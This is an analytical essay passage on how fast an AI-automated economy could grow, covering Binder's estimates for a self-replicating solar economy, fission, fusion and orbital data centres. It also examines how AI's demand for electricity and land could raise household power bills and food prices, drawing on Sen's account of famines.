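Damon Binder bases his estimate of a yearly doubling, mentioned earlier, on American input-output tables, which show what industries buy from each other. He adds the machines and buildings that each industry needs, then looks for the mix of industries that can all grow at the same rate when the economy reinvests everything it makes. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest such rate.

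With robots and computers in place of workers, factories running as they would in a wartime emergency, and no offices for human staff, the production methods of 2017 allow growth of 1.15 a year. The economy then doubles in

0.69 / 1.15 = 0.60 years,

or about seven months. If everything runs on electricity from today's kind of solar farm, the rate falls to 0.48 and the doubling time rises to 17 months. Power generation becomes the slowest part of the economy to reproduce, with a payback time of 1.6 years, compared with about a month for machine tools.

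The time needed to make steel and machinery also limits growth. Even if supplying energy took no resources, the rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5. Construction delays slow growth too. A similar calculation in Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) that allows for them gives 0.88 a year, or a doubling in nine and a half months.

The series also compares electricity grids that each use a single source. The next table converts its growth rates to doubling times. The 2035 technology is based on projections from a US government laboratory.

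| Source of all electricity | Growth per year, 2023 technology | Doubling time | Doubling time, 2035 technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | 0.79 | 10.5 months | not given |
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 14 months | 11 months |
| Wind | 0.57 | 15 months | 12 months |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 17 months | 16 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.37 | 22 months | 17 months |

The solar figures differ from the 0.48 above because the two calculations use different assumptions. One reader objected that four hours of batteries could not supply a solar grid overnight, and Binder agreed. Together, the calculations suggest that a solar economy using today's methods would take one to two years to double.

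Fossil fuels look better in the table than they would be in practice. Constructing enough machinery and buildings for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate.

All these rates apply to an economy that has already shifted from consumer goods to heavy industry, a shift that would itself take several years. In Binder (2026), *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, electricity generation first doubles in about four years, then again in another two.

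### A solar system designed to copy itself

Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, mostly because manufacturers build them to last for decades. Durability would matter much less in a fast-growing economy. If the number of panels doubled every 16 days, those that existed a year earlier would make up about one seven-millionth of the total.

Binder therefore designed a panel to last one year. It is a plastic film that machines would roll out across the ground and pin down with steel staples. The film contains two thin layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light strongly. The top layer captures visible light and the bottom one near-infrared. A square metre weighs about 100 grams, roughly a hundredth as much as an ordinary panel.

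Making that square metre takes 4.08 MJ. In a sunny place it would deliver 40 watts on average, counting nights, so the film's payback time is

4,080,000 J / 40 W = 102,000 seconds,

or 28 hours. The rest of the system takes more energy than the film. For a solar farm with storage that sends its power 1,000 km, each watt of average supply needs:

- 0.15 MJ for panels;
- 0.57 MJ for cables, voltage converters and the transmission line;
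- 0.17 MJ for batteries.

The total is 0.90 MJ per watt, which gives an energy payback time of 10.4 days. The iron batteries turn iron ore into iron as they charge and let it rust as they discharge. They return only about 55% of the energy used to charge them, but their main material costs almost nothing. Lithium batteries return 85% to 90% but need about ten times as much material for the same storage.

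A payback time of 10.4 days would allow the supply to double every week if building the factories took no energy. Binder accounts for the factories by calculating how long each must run before the energy used to make its output equals the energy used to build it. An aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 million MJ to build. It makes 810 tonnes of metal a year, which takes 62 million MJ, so it reaches that point after about 16 days.

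A factory that runs for decades adds almost nothing to the energy cost of each product. In an economy growing at rate g, however, the average machine is only 1/g old, so its products have to carry much more of its cost. The full payback time becomes

T = 10.4 + 154 × g,

where g is the growth rate per day and 154 sums up the factories' energy costs. Since g cannot exceed 1/T, the fastest possible rate is 0.054 a day. The payback time is then 19 days and the doubling time 13 days. Allowing for the time it takes to process materials and build the factories brings the doubling time to 16 days.

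| Design | Payback time without factories | Shortest doubling time with factories and delays |
|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no storage | 1.7 days | 9 days |
| Power used on site, with storage | 4.3 days | 10 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 days | 23 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 days | 16 days |

Storage speeds up growth over long distances because the transmission line can carry a steady current. Without storage, the line needs enough metal to carry the midday peak and sits idle at night.

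Many of these numbers are guesses. Binder used the AI model Claude to help design the system, size the factories and estimate how long they would take to build, and he warns against taking the exact figures too seriously. As a check, he repeated the calculation with the factories and supply chains of today's economy. The doubling time without delays rose from 13 days to 32, which is still far shorter than the 17 months possible with present solar farms.

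AI data centres could draw 30 GW at the end of 2025, and 9.4 doublings would bring that to the world's present energy use. Those doublings would take more than 13 years at 17 months each, or five months at 16 days each.

### How far present methods are from the physical minimum

Chemistry sets a minimum for the energy needed to make a material. Iron ore, for example, contains iron bound to oxygen, and any process that separates them needs at least a certain amount of energy. Chemists can calculate this minimum, the Gibbs free energy, from standard tables.

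| Material | Energy used now, MJ per kg | Minimum, MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 13 | 6.6 |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |
| Silicon switches | 66 | 8 |

The real gap is somewhat smaller than the gap in the table, because the present figures are based on the fuel power stations burn rather than the electricity they deliver. The best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice the minimum energy, and decades of work have hardly improved on that.

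For some materials, the chemical minimum energy is almost irrelevant in practice. Turning copper ore into metal can in theory release energy, because oxidising the ore's sulphur gives off energy, but miners have to dig up and process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper. Titanium production uses far more energy than the minimum, yet every attempt to replace the present process has failed.

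If making every material in Binder's system took only the minimum energy, the payback time would fall from 10.4 days to 3.4. This gain is modest compared with the fall from a year to ten days, which comes mainly from using much less material. His estimate therefore depends on whether such flimsy equipment would work, not on a breakthrough in chemistry.

### Scarce minerals

Thin panels still need some rare elements. The table shows when Binder's system would use up known reserves, meaning deposits that companies could mine profitably today. The last column gives those reserves divided by the amount needed per terawatt.

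| Element | Needed for 100 TW, million tonnes | Known reserves, million tonnes | Power supply that would use up reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | at most 0.19 | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 1.2 | 6.0 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 26 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 88 | 980 | 1,100 TW |

Caesium and iodine would run short at three or four times the world's present energy use. Seawater contains enough iodine for any plausible number of panels, although extracting it would cost more. Caesium is harder to replace in this design, but Binder expects other perovskites could work without it. Ordinary silicon panels need neither element, so the worst outcome would be a return to heavier panels and slower growth.

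Copper may limit the construction of solar panels earlier than Binder claims. He writes that it would begin to do so only once panels covered most of the world's land and supplied about 6,000 TW. But the identified deposits in his table, including those not yet worth mining, hold 1,500 million tonnes of copper, enough for about 1,700 TW. His claim holds only if miners also find and use the undiscovered deposits that geologists expect, which would bring the total to between 5,000 and 6,000 million tonnes.

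Copper would become expensive before it ran out. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an economy ten times the present size would have to mine ore with about 0.15% copper, compared with 0.5% today, and would need 3.3 times as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. Below about 0.1%, most copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock instead of in separate mineral grains, and extracting them would take an estimated hundred to a thousand times as much energy.

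Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. An aluminium cable needs a cross-section about 60% larger to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Aluminium is so common in Earth's crust that the main limit on supplying it is energy.

Because the panels are short-lived, owners would have to replace the whole system every year once growth stopped. Replacement would take only about 3% of the energy the system produced, but a 100 TW system contains 88 million tonnes of copper, nearly four times what the world now mines in a year. The owners would have to recycle almost all of that copper or switch to panels that last longer.

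### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Binder's two estimates of the doubling time, about a year and about two weeks, apply to different periods. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar set out a sequence in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note.

At first, people would still do the physical work while AI told them how to do it better. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold, because workers might become twice as productive, firms might become three times as well organised, and twice as many people might do manual work. This would be a one-time gain, since there is a limit to how fast human bodies can work.

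Robots would then take over the physical work and begin to build their own replacements. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how fast the number of robots would double at first:

- American manufacturers produce value each year equal to about half the value of their buildings and machines, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Better management by AI might shorten this to a year or less.
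- A humanoid robot that cost $100,000 and did $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months. Building the factories to make it would lengthen this to between one and two years, and cheaper AI labour might bring it back to about a year.

The most recent doubling took six years. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, as manufacturers gain experience.

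In the last stage, tiny machines would assemble products atom by atom. Davidson and Hadshar use animal breeding rates to estimate how fast such machines might copy themselves. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks.

Binder's yearly doubling fits the start of the robot stage because it uses existing production methods. His solar design fits later in the same stage, after AI has had time to redesign industry but before it has invented atomic assembly. He doubts that tiny machines would speed up energy production much if they still had to store power overnight and send it long distances. If they used the power where they collected it, the supply might double in several days.

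### Whether it would work

Some parts of Binder's design do not yet exist outside laboratories. Manufacturers have not produced his two-layer perovskite panels on a large scale, and moisture can ruin their crystals. The battery's catalyst would have to last a year, but researchers have run it for only hundreds of hours.

Neither problem would change the result much. If the panels were half as efficient as he assumes, the system would need twice as much film and its payback time would rise from 10.4 days to about 12. A simpler catalyst would lower the battery's efficiency from 55% to about 50%. If the whole thin-film approach failed, the effect would be larger, because builders would have to use something closer to present panels.

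Robots and chips are a more serious difficulty. They have long supply chains, and Binder accepts that making them might slow growth more than energy does. One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that advanced chip-making might be the main obstacle to doubling the economy every year, because money alone may not expand such a complicated industry quickly. Another suggested that factories could expand production of less advanced chips more easily.

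Binder replied that chips make up only a small part of the equipment in a fully automated economy, so builders could make up for long waits by expanding chip-making early. But he had not studied the industry in detail and conceded that he might have missed a bottleneck within a broader category in his tables. His estimate also assumes that AI needs about as much computation as a brain. If it needed a thousand times as much, chips could slow growth considerably.

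His own treatment of delays shows why long waits matter. Suppose an economy would grow at rate k if new equipment started work at once, but each piece takes a time τ to begin producing. The actual growth rate g satisfies

g = k × e^(−gτ).

If k is 1.15 a year and everything takes two years to build, g falls to 0.46 and the economy doubles in 18 months. Even if k rises to 20, doubling takes six months because the two-year delay remains. Cheap energy therefore cannot produce a doubling in weeks if the economy also depends on equipment that takes years to make. Chip factories now take about two years to build, so the two-week doubling is best read as a limit for energy supply alone.

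Some readers doubted that anyone would want so much production, and one asked who would buy a car every other day. Others answered that rival countries might keep building weapons, or that rulers might want to remake the world, and that neither has a natural stopping point. In Binder's calculations, the economy would still double every 20 months if people consumed half of what it produced and reinvested the rest.

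Vasco Grilo's earlier objection, made when he reposted Moorhouse's interview, was that Binder shows only what is possible. That is fair, since an upper bound can't show more. A short payback time rules out one reason for slow growth, but it doesn't establish how likely it is that robots will replace workers, that governments will allow it, or that companies will build this way. Binder accepts that forecasts of slow growth may be right if full automation never happens.

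Physical possibility still matters to the question of AI dominance, because the physical cost of energy can restrain AI only if it is high, and Binder's analysis suggests it is low. Even if he is too optimistic by a factor of ten, the energy supply could double about every five months.

### Fission

Binder expects that a nuclear plant built with the minimum energy physically required would generate that much energy in days to weeks, as would solar power. He prefers solar because nuclear plants are large and take a long time to build. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, each took about ten years to build and together cost more than $30 billion for 2.2 GW of capacity.

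The formula for delays shows how much construction time slows growth. Suppose a reactor's payback time is two weeks. If builders could finish it at once, capacity could double in ten days. If construction takes five years and uses energy at a steady rate, the average joule is spent two and a half years before the plant starts, and the doubling time is about seven months. If builders could finish a reactor in six months, the doubling time would fall to about six weeks.

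Fission also needs fuel. Known uranium deposits hold roughly 8 million tonnes, and the world's reactors use somewhat less than 70,000 tonnes a year to produce about 0.3 TW. Supplying 20 TW with the same kinds of reactors would use up those deposits in about two years. Breeder reactors get many times as much energy from each tonne, and seawater contains billions of tonnes of uranium at low concentration. Fission could therefore power a much larger economy, but only with fuel technology that few countries use today.

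### Fusion

Fusion reactors would join light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones. Their fuel would be nearly free, since seawater contains vast amounts of deuterium. Most designs also need tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that is very rare in nature. The reactor would have to make its own tritium by bombarding lithium with neutrons, which nobody has yet done at the scale of a power plant.

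No fusion plant yet sells electricity. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California ran the first fusion experiment to release more energy than the laser delivered to its target, producing 3.15 MJ from a 2.05 MJ pulse. But the lasers drew about 300 MJ from the grid, so a power plant would need to produce roughly a hundred times more fusion energy per unit of electricity drawn before it had any surplus.

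The international ITER project in France is building an experimental fusion reactor that confines hot fuel with magnets. It will not generate electricity. In 2024 the project moved the start of its main deuterium-tritium operation to 2039.

Private developers have set much earlier dates. Helion agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with at least 50 MW from 2028. Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced in 2024 that it would build a 400 MW plant in Virginia, to open in the early 2030s. These dates are company targets, and nobody has operated this kind of machine before.

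Nobody can know what such plants will cost until someone has built several, but free fuel would help little if they were expensive. Suppose a plant runs 90% of the time and its owners repay the construction cost over 30 years at 7% interest. If construction costs $5,000 per kilowatt, the repayments come to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. At $15,000, they come to 15 cents. Staff and repairs would cost extra.

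A fusion reactor is expensive because it has to keep magnets close to absolute zero a few metres from fuel at more than 100 million degrees. Neutrons from the reaction also gradually damage the inner walls, which operators have to replace using remote-controlled equipment.

Robots might eventually make all this cheap, because the materials take only modest energy to make. ITER's reactor weighs about 23,000 tonnes and should release 500 MW of heat. If a power plant of the same weight turned 40% of that heat into electricity, and its materials took as much energy per kilogram to make as steel, it would generate as much energy as its materials took in about 17 days. The true time would be several times longer, because this estimate leaves out the buildings, the special materials in the magnets and the power the plant uses itself. Even so, fusion's main physical requirement would probably be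 the time and precision needed to build the machine.

### Solar power and data centres in orbit

Solar panels in orbit take up no land, and in orbits that follow the line between day and night they stay in the sun almost all year. Sunlight there carries about 1,360 watts per square metre, so a 25% efficient panel would deliver 340 watts per square metre, over eight times as much as Binder's film on the ground.

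Sending the power to Earth would waste part of it and add heat. Companies would avoid this by putting the computers in orbit too and sending down only data. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the American communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. If each supplied 100 kW of computing, a million of them would have about three times the power of all AI data centres at the end of 2025.

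Cooling is difficult because there is no air or water to carry heat away, so satellites have to radiate all of it. A surface at temperature T radiates

ε × σ × T^4

watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10^-8 and ε, which measures how well the surface radiates, is about 0.9 for a good radiator. At 300 kelvin (27 °C), a flat radiator gives off about 830 watts per square metre from its two sides together. A 1 GW data centre would need at least 1.2 square kilometres of radiator and about 3 square kilometres of solar panels. The radiator would have to be larger if it also absorbed sunlight or heat from Earth. The area is large but smaller than that of the panels, so heat adds to the weight of a satellite without making the idea impossible.

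Weight is the bigger problem, because commercial launches cost thousands of dollars per kilogram. An Nvidia server with eight H100 chips weighs about 130 kg and draws up to 10 kW, or about 13 kg per kilowatt at full power, before adding panels, radiators or fuel. Designers could remove much of the casing but would have to protect the chips from radiation.

The table assumes a launch price of $2,000 per kilogram, which is currently optimistic. The last column shows how far that price would have to fall for the launch to cost no more than five years of electricity for a kilowatt of computing on the ground, which is $4,400.

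| Satellite weight per kilowatt | Launch cost at $2,000 per kg | Launch price that matches the electricity saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | $20,000 | $440 per kg |
| 20 kg | $40,000 | $220 per kg |
| 50 kg | $100,000 | $88 per kg |

If the data centre weighed 20 kg per kilowatt, launching it would cost about as much as building an entire one on the ground. Technicians also could not easily replace failed parts in orbit. Companies might accept a higher cost to avoid waiting years for a grid connection, but that advantage would shrink as grids caught up with demand.

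Cheaper rockets would still use a lot of energy. SpaceX designed its Starship rocket to lift about 100 tonnes, and each launch burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane, or about 500 MJ for each kilogram of cargo. At 20 kg per kilowatt, a satellite would take almost four months to generate as much energy as its launch used. An orbital power supply that had to make its own rocket fuel could therefore double no faster than about every 80 days, compared with every 16 days for Binder's system on the ground.

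AI-run industry would therefore have reason to build on the ground first and expand into orbit once land or Earth's capacity to shed heat ran short. If governments reserved land for people before then, industry could move to orbit sooner and accept slower growth. Based on the launch figures, moving early would probably delay its expansion by months or years, provided that robots could build the rockets.

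## Whether human consumption competes with AI for energy and land

How much AI's energy use takes from people depends on how far the energy supply can still grow. Supply may be nearly fixed for some years, because power plants and power lines take time to build, and during that time more energy for AI would leave less for people. Once construction catches up, AI can use far more energy without reducing what people get. Robots that could double the energy supply every few months would make energy plentiful for a time, but they would also fill the available land sooner. If AI grows until land, sunlight or Earth's capacity to shed heat runs out, any further growth will again reduce what is left for people.

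### How much AI takes from other users

A short formula covers the first two situations. Let ε_s be the supply elasticity of electricity and ε_d the elasticity of other users' demand. If AI adds a small fraction δ to total demand, the price rises by about

δ / (ε_s + ε_d).

Other users then give up a share of the electricity that AI takes, equal to

ε_d / (ε_s + ε_d).

Extra generation supplies the rest. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) cites a short-run demand elasticity of about 0.1, so a 10% price rise cuts use by only about 1%. The table uses that figure and assumes AI makes up 5% of total demand.

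| Supply elasticity | Price rise | Share of AI's electricity that others give up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed supply) | 50% | all of it |
| 0.1 | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 4.5% | 9% |
| 5 | 1% | 2% |

If the supply of electricity is fixed, each kilowatt-hour AI uses leaves one less for everyone else. Most households would use almost as much electricity as before, but they would pay much more for it and cut back on other things.

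### What has happened to American electricity bills

Within the United States, electricity supply is closest to fixed in the area served by PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions to set what it pays power plants for being available when demand peaks in a future year. According to Hammer's *Data Centers Added $29 Billion to Power Bills in 13 States*, the price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024/25 to $325 for 2028/29, and would have reached $554.72 without a price cap. Even at eleven times the 2024/25 price, PJM secured 6,831 MW less than it needed.

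PJM's independent market monitor estimates that data centre demand added $29.4 billion to the cost of four auctions. Plant closures and new rules also raised prices. Only part of the increase reaches households, because these payments are a small part of a bill. Tom's Guide's *AI data centers are hiking electric bills for millions* reports that PJM expected them to add 1.5% to 5% to some household bills.

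Data centres also raise the wholesale price of electricity itself. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimates that data centres had raised it by 6.9% nationally and 15% in northern Virginia by 2025. In its preferred scenario, the national increase reaches 12.3% by 2028. The paper's model works out which power plants would run in each hour, starting with the cheapest, and compares the results with and without data centres.

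Watten and colleagues, by contrast, estimate that data centres lowered American household electricity prices between 2015 and 2024. Simply comparing states could mislead, because developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. The researchers therefore use the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947. Fibre-optic cables often follow those highways and attract data centres, but the 1947 plan should not otherwise affect today's electricity prices once population and income are taken into account.

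By this method, a rise of one natural-log unit in data-centre capacity, or about 2.7-fold, lowered household prices by 3.5%, with a 95% interval from 1.4% to 12.1%. A doubling of capacity corresponds to a fall of about 2.4%.

Prices can fall because much of a household's bill pays for wires and power plants that cost the same however much electricity people use. A new customer who pays more than the extra cost of serving them helps pay for that equipment. Watten and colleagues show that average prices fall if supplying one more unit, including enough capacity for peak demand, costs less than the present average price.

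The evidence for an actual fall is not strong, because the effect is close to zero when the study instead compares each state with itself over time. The highway plan can't be used for this comparison because it never changes. Watten works at the Electric Power Research Institute, which electricity companies largely fund, though the paper clearly warns that supply shortages could reverse its result.

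Other studies mostly find small average increases:

- New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) compared ZIP codes where data centres opened with others that had similar bills beforehand. Bills rose by about $0.90 a month more where data centres opened, a difference that could easily be chance.
- Researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania studied 42 utilities between 2020 and 2025. According to Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*, they attribute 0.17 cents per kilowatt-hour to new data centres, about 4% of the rise in household prices.
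- Allianz estimates an average effect of 0.6%. At the most exposed utilities, however, data centres account for 7.8 percentage points of a 24.5% rise between 2020 and 2024.

These results are compatible with the higher wholesale prices that Kay and colleagues report. Wholesale power is only part of a bill, and utilities often take years to pass on their costs. Most of the household data also end in 2024, before the worst shortages. The average effect can also stay small even if households in a few regions pay much more.

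In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) show that data centres' effect on electricity supply and prices depends on which power plants and lines companies can build. They model 371 data-centre projects announced in Texas, which would draw up to 38.9 GW by 2030. Without new power plants or lines, the shortfall would be 9.5% to 13.4% of the electricity supplied. If companies expanded both, but could put new gas plants only at existing sites, they could meet all the demand. Household electricity would then cost an extra 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in the summer season, or $16.40 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kWh. Allowing gas plants beside the data centres would cut the increase to 0.92 cents.

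### Who pays for the new equipment

Regulators also affect bills by deciding how to divide the cost of new lines and power plants. A Cornell University study published in November 2026 examined spending on four large American grids. According to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income*, data centres were responsible for $8.25 billion of grid costs in 2025 but paid about $3 billion. Households were responsible for just under $3.5 billion and paid more than $16 billion.

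The study attributes households' overpayment to formulas that divide costs according to past consumption. A data centre that has not opened has no past consumption, so existing customers pay for the lines it will need. Households paid at least $12.5 billion more than the costs they caused, but data centres paid only about $5 billion less than theirs, so other customers must have underpaid too.

*Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025) describes how utilities compete for technology companies by offering them discounts and recovering the money from other customers. Contracts with data centres can also benefit households. The Indiana utility NIPSCO expects its agreements to eventually save residential customers $7 to $9 a month, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How much are data centers affecting your electric bill?*.

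### When supply can grow

When high prices lead companies to build more power plants, the price falls back towards the cost of producing electricity from the newest plants, and people can again buy as much as before at that price. AI then takes little electricity from them, however much it uses. If technology makes new plants cheaper than old ones, people may even pay less than they did before AI arrived. In the United States, electricity demand grew throughout the second half of the twentieth century while inflation-adjusted prices fell.

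Prices stay high if demand keeps growing faster than builders can add supply. According to the IEA forecasts given earlier, this is a problem in some regions now but not worldwide.

People also lose money while they wait for prices to fall. Kay and colleagues estimate that about half of the extra money generators receive goes to plants that would have run anyway, at the same cost. For those plants, the higher price simply transfers money from electricity users to the owners. Later price cuts do not return that money, and a household that has fallen into debt over its bills may not recover quickly.

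### The land that feeds one person

Once AI has filled the available land, nobody can make more land in response to high prices. People use more land for food than for anything else, and we can roughly estimate what AI could do with that land instead.

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization puts the world's cropland at about 1.6 billion hectares, or roughly 0.2 hectares per person. That is 2,000 square metres. The IPCC estimates that sunlight at ground level averages about 185 watts per square metre worldwide, counting nights and clouds, so 200 is a fair round number for farmland. Each person's cropland therefore receives

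2,000 × 200 W = 400 kW.

Ordinary solar panels turn about 20% of sunlight into electricity, so they would produce 80 kW. This would run 4,000 machines as efficient as the brain, at 20 W each, or about 107 brain-equivalents on chips like those sold through 2025, at the 750 W each calculated earlier.

Growing one person's food on average cropland uses land that could otherwise supply AI with about 800 times the 100 W a human body runs on. By the same calculation, all cropland could supply 640 TW, or 32 times the world's present energy use.

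The 80 kW figure applies only if panels cover every square metre. Solar farms today leave wide gaps between rows and average closer to 10 watts of electricity per square metre of site. At that rate, the same land would give 20 kW, or 200 times the body's use. Some cropland also grows cotton or fuel instead of food. But the calculation leaves out pasture, which takes up about twice as much land as crops.

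### What a solar company would pay for a field

Panels producing 80 kW would generate about 701,000 kWh a year. If electricity sells for p dollars per kilowatt-hour and costs c to produce, including the panels, the most a solar company could pay in rent for the land is

701,000 × (p − c).

The International Renewable Energy Agency put the average cost of electricity from new large solar farms at 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, without storage. The 1-cent figure in the table is an assumption about what robots might achieve.

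| Price of electricity | Cost of producing it | Highest yearly rent for one person's cropland |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 cents | 4.3 cents | $0 |
| 5 cents | 4.3 cents | $4,900 |
| 5 cents | 1 cent | $28,000 |
| 10 cents | 1 cent | $63,000 |

American farmers pay about $160 a year to rent an acre of cropland, according to the US Department of Agriculture, or around $80 for 0.2 hectares. Based on the figures in the second row, a solar company could afford to pay about sixty times as much.

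Solar companies rarely have to pay anything like that today, because they need so little of the world's land. If one farmer asks for $4,900, a neighbour will accept much less. Companies can also build in deserts. Covering the Sahara with panels averaging 40 watts per square metre would yield about 360 TW, 18 times what the world uses now. While such land remains available, competition between landowners keeps rents low, and competition between power companies keeps the price of electricity close to its cost.

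Rents could approach the amounts in the table once suitable land ran short. Farmers would have to pay those rents to keep growing food, which would raise food prices. People near cities and power lines would be affected first, because land there is already most valuable to both farmers and data-centre companies.

If waste heat were limited, people and AI would compete in a similar way for energy from sources that add heat, such as nuclear plants. Moving industry into space could relieve both shortages, but on Earth they would be permanent.

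### Making food with electricity

People could need much less land if they stopped growing food with sunlight. Crops waste nearly all the light that falls on them, and much of the harvest goes to animals. A more efficient process uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, then feeds the hydrogen, carbon dioxide and nutrients to bacteria. The dried bacteria form a protein-rich powder.

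In a 2021 *PNAS* paper, Leger and colleagues modelled growing bacteria for food using electricity from solar panels. They found that this could produce over ten times as much protein per unit of land as any staple crop, and at least twice as many calories.

If the whole process turns a fifth of the electricity into food energy, feeding a 100 W body takes 500 W of electricity, or about 12.5 square metres of panels. The middle row of the next table is for someone who eats only maize, grown at 10 tonnes per hectare.

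| Source of food | Land per person | Electricity panels on that land could supply | Multiple of the body's energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cropland | 2,000 m² | 80 kW | 800 |
| High-yield maize | 210 m² | 8.4 kW | 84 |
| Electricity and bacteria | 12.5 m² | 0.5 kW | 5 |

Producing food with electricity would take 160 times less land than growing it on average cropland. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one person's food would cost about $220 a year. Feeding everyone this way would take about 4 TW, a fifth of the world's present energy use.

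A healthy diet also needs fats, carbohydrates and vitamins, and many people would refuse to live mainly on bacteria. The equipment adds to the cost, and the industry is tiny. Solar Foods, a Finnish company, opened a factory in 2024 that can make 160 tonnes of protein powder a year, which has about as many calories as a thousand people eat in that time.

### Why plenty of food may not be enough

If AI covered all cropland with solar panels and generated 640 TW, it could feed everyone by this method with less than 1% of that power. Scarcity alone would not starve anyone, but people could still starve if they had no way to obtain a share of the power or the food.

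The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that a famine can begin when many people lose their ways of getting food, even if the total supply has barely fallen. People may grow food, buy it with wages or other income, or receive it from a government or relatives. Sen calls the goods a person can legally obtain their entitlement.

Sen's main example is the Bengal famine of 1943, which by his estimate killed about three million people. He calculates that the food supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Military spending had raised incomes in Calcutta and pushed up the price of rice, while farm labourers' wages lagged far behind. Later historians, including Cormac Ó Gráda, argue that the shortage was more serious than Sen calculated, but a shortage does not explain why labourers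 died while better-paid people in Calcutta could still buy rice.

An AI boom could harm people in the same way. If food prices tripled while a labourer's pay rose by a quarter, the pay would buy only 42% as much food as before, even if farms produced as much as ever.

Smith gives two examples of people losing local resources to richer buyers far away. Farming businesses use most of the water in the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. In India in the late 1800s, land that could have fed local people grew crops for sale elsewhere, which probably worsened a famine that killed millions.

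The Indian case fits Sen's account closely. The Colorado is a weaker example of market forces, because law and old agreements decide who gets most of the water. Many farms have older rights than cities, and they keep the water even where city residents would pay more for it. This suggests that legal rights can protect people from richer buyers if the people who need the resource hold the rights.

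### Landowners, shareholders and workers

A rise in land rents harms some people and enriches others. Suppose the yearly rent on 0.2 hectares rises by $4,900 and food prices rise to match. Someone with no land pays $4,900 more for food each year. Someone who owns 0.2 hectares also pays $4,900 more for food but collects $4,900 more in rent, so they lose nothing. An owner of 20 hectares gains about $490,000 a year.

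If everyone owned an equal share of cropland, they could always afford the food grown on it, however much solar companies offered for the land. But land is very unequally distributed. Lowder, Sánchez and Bertini estimated in 2021 that the largest 1% of farms operate more than 70% of the world's farmland.

Owning shares in AI companies would protect people from higher energy and food prices. Higher electricity prices by themselves reduce these companies' profits, but prices would rise because AI was earning enough to outbid other users. Shareholders would receive those earnings for as long as people controlled the companies, so they could afford food that had become too expensive for workers without shares.

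The worker is worst off if pay cannot rise above the cost of using a machine instead. If energy were the only cost of computing, a day's work could earn at most 6 kWh at the central estimate of the brain's computation, as calculated earlier. A day's food from average cropland would cost the equivalent of 1,920 kWh if solar panels were free and solar companies could use all the land. A day's food made with electricity would cost 12 kWh, twice the worker's pay. If matching a brain took a hundred times more computation, the maximum pay would be 600 kWh a day, which would cover food made with electricity but less than a third of the cost of food from crops.

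Other income could easily close a gap of 6 kWh per person per day. For 8 billion people, that gap is about 2 TW, or 0.3% of what solar panels on all cropland could generate. A government able to tax AI could pay for this, but someone would have to make it do so.

### Which goods people and AI compete for

The next table ranks people's uses of land and energy by how much electricity each would take from AI if all land were in use. The figure for built-up land is based on the 1.5 million square kilometres given earlier, divided by the world's population.

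| What an average person uses | Amount | Electricity AI could have instead |
|---|---|---|
| Food from crops | 2,000 m² of land | 80 kW |
| Homes, roads and other built-up land | 180 m² of land | 7 kW |
| Energy of all kinds | 2.5 kW | at most 2.5 kW |
| Food made with electricity | 0.5 kW | 0.5 kW |

At present, people compete with data centres mainly for electricity in crowded regions, and for products such as computer memory that come from the same factories. Data centres barely affect food supplies. They take up little land, and although manufacturers make nitrogen fertiliser from natural gas, Watten and colleagues calculate that the gas burned to power data centres in 2024 was about 2% of American gas use.

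If supply catches up with demand, people will compete with AI mostly for particular places, such as land near a city or a strong grid connection. If Earth fills up, they will compete for everything that needs land, especially food crops. Built-up land would be less of a problem, because solar panels can go on roofs. Music, software and medical knowledge would remain easy to share, since one person's copy does not use up anyone else's.

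Cropland covers about 11% of the world's land, so a law that reserved all of it for growing people's food would still leave nearly nine tenths of the land for AI. Such a law would protect farmers and their customers from solar companies' bids for the land, but people without money would still need help buying food.
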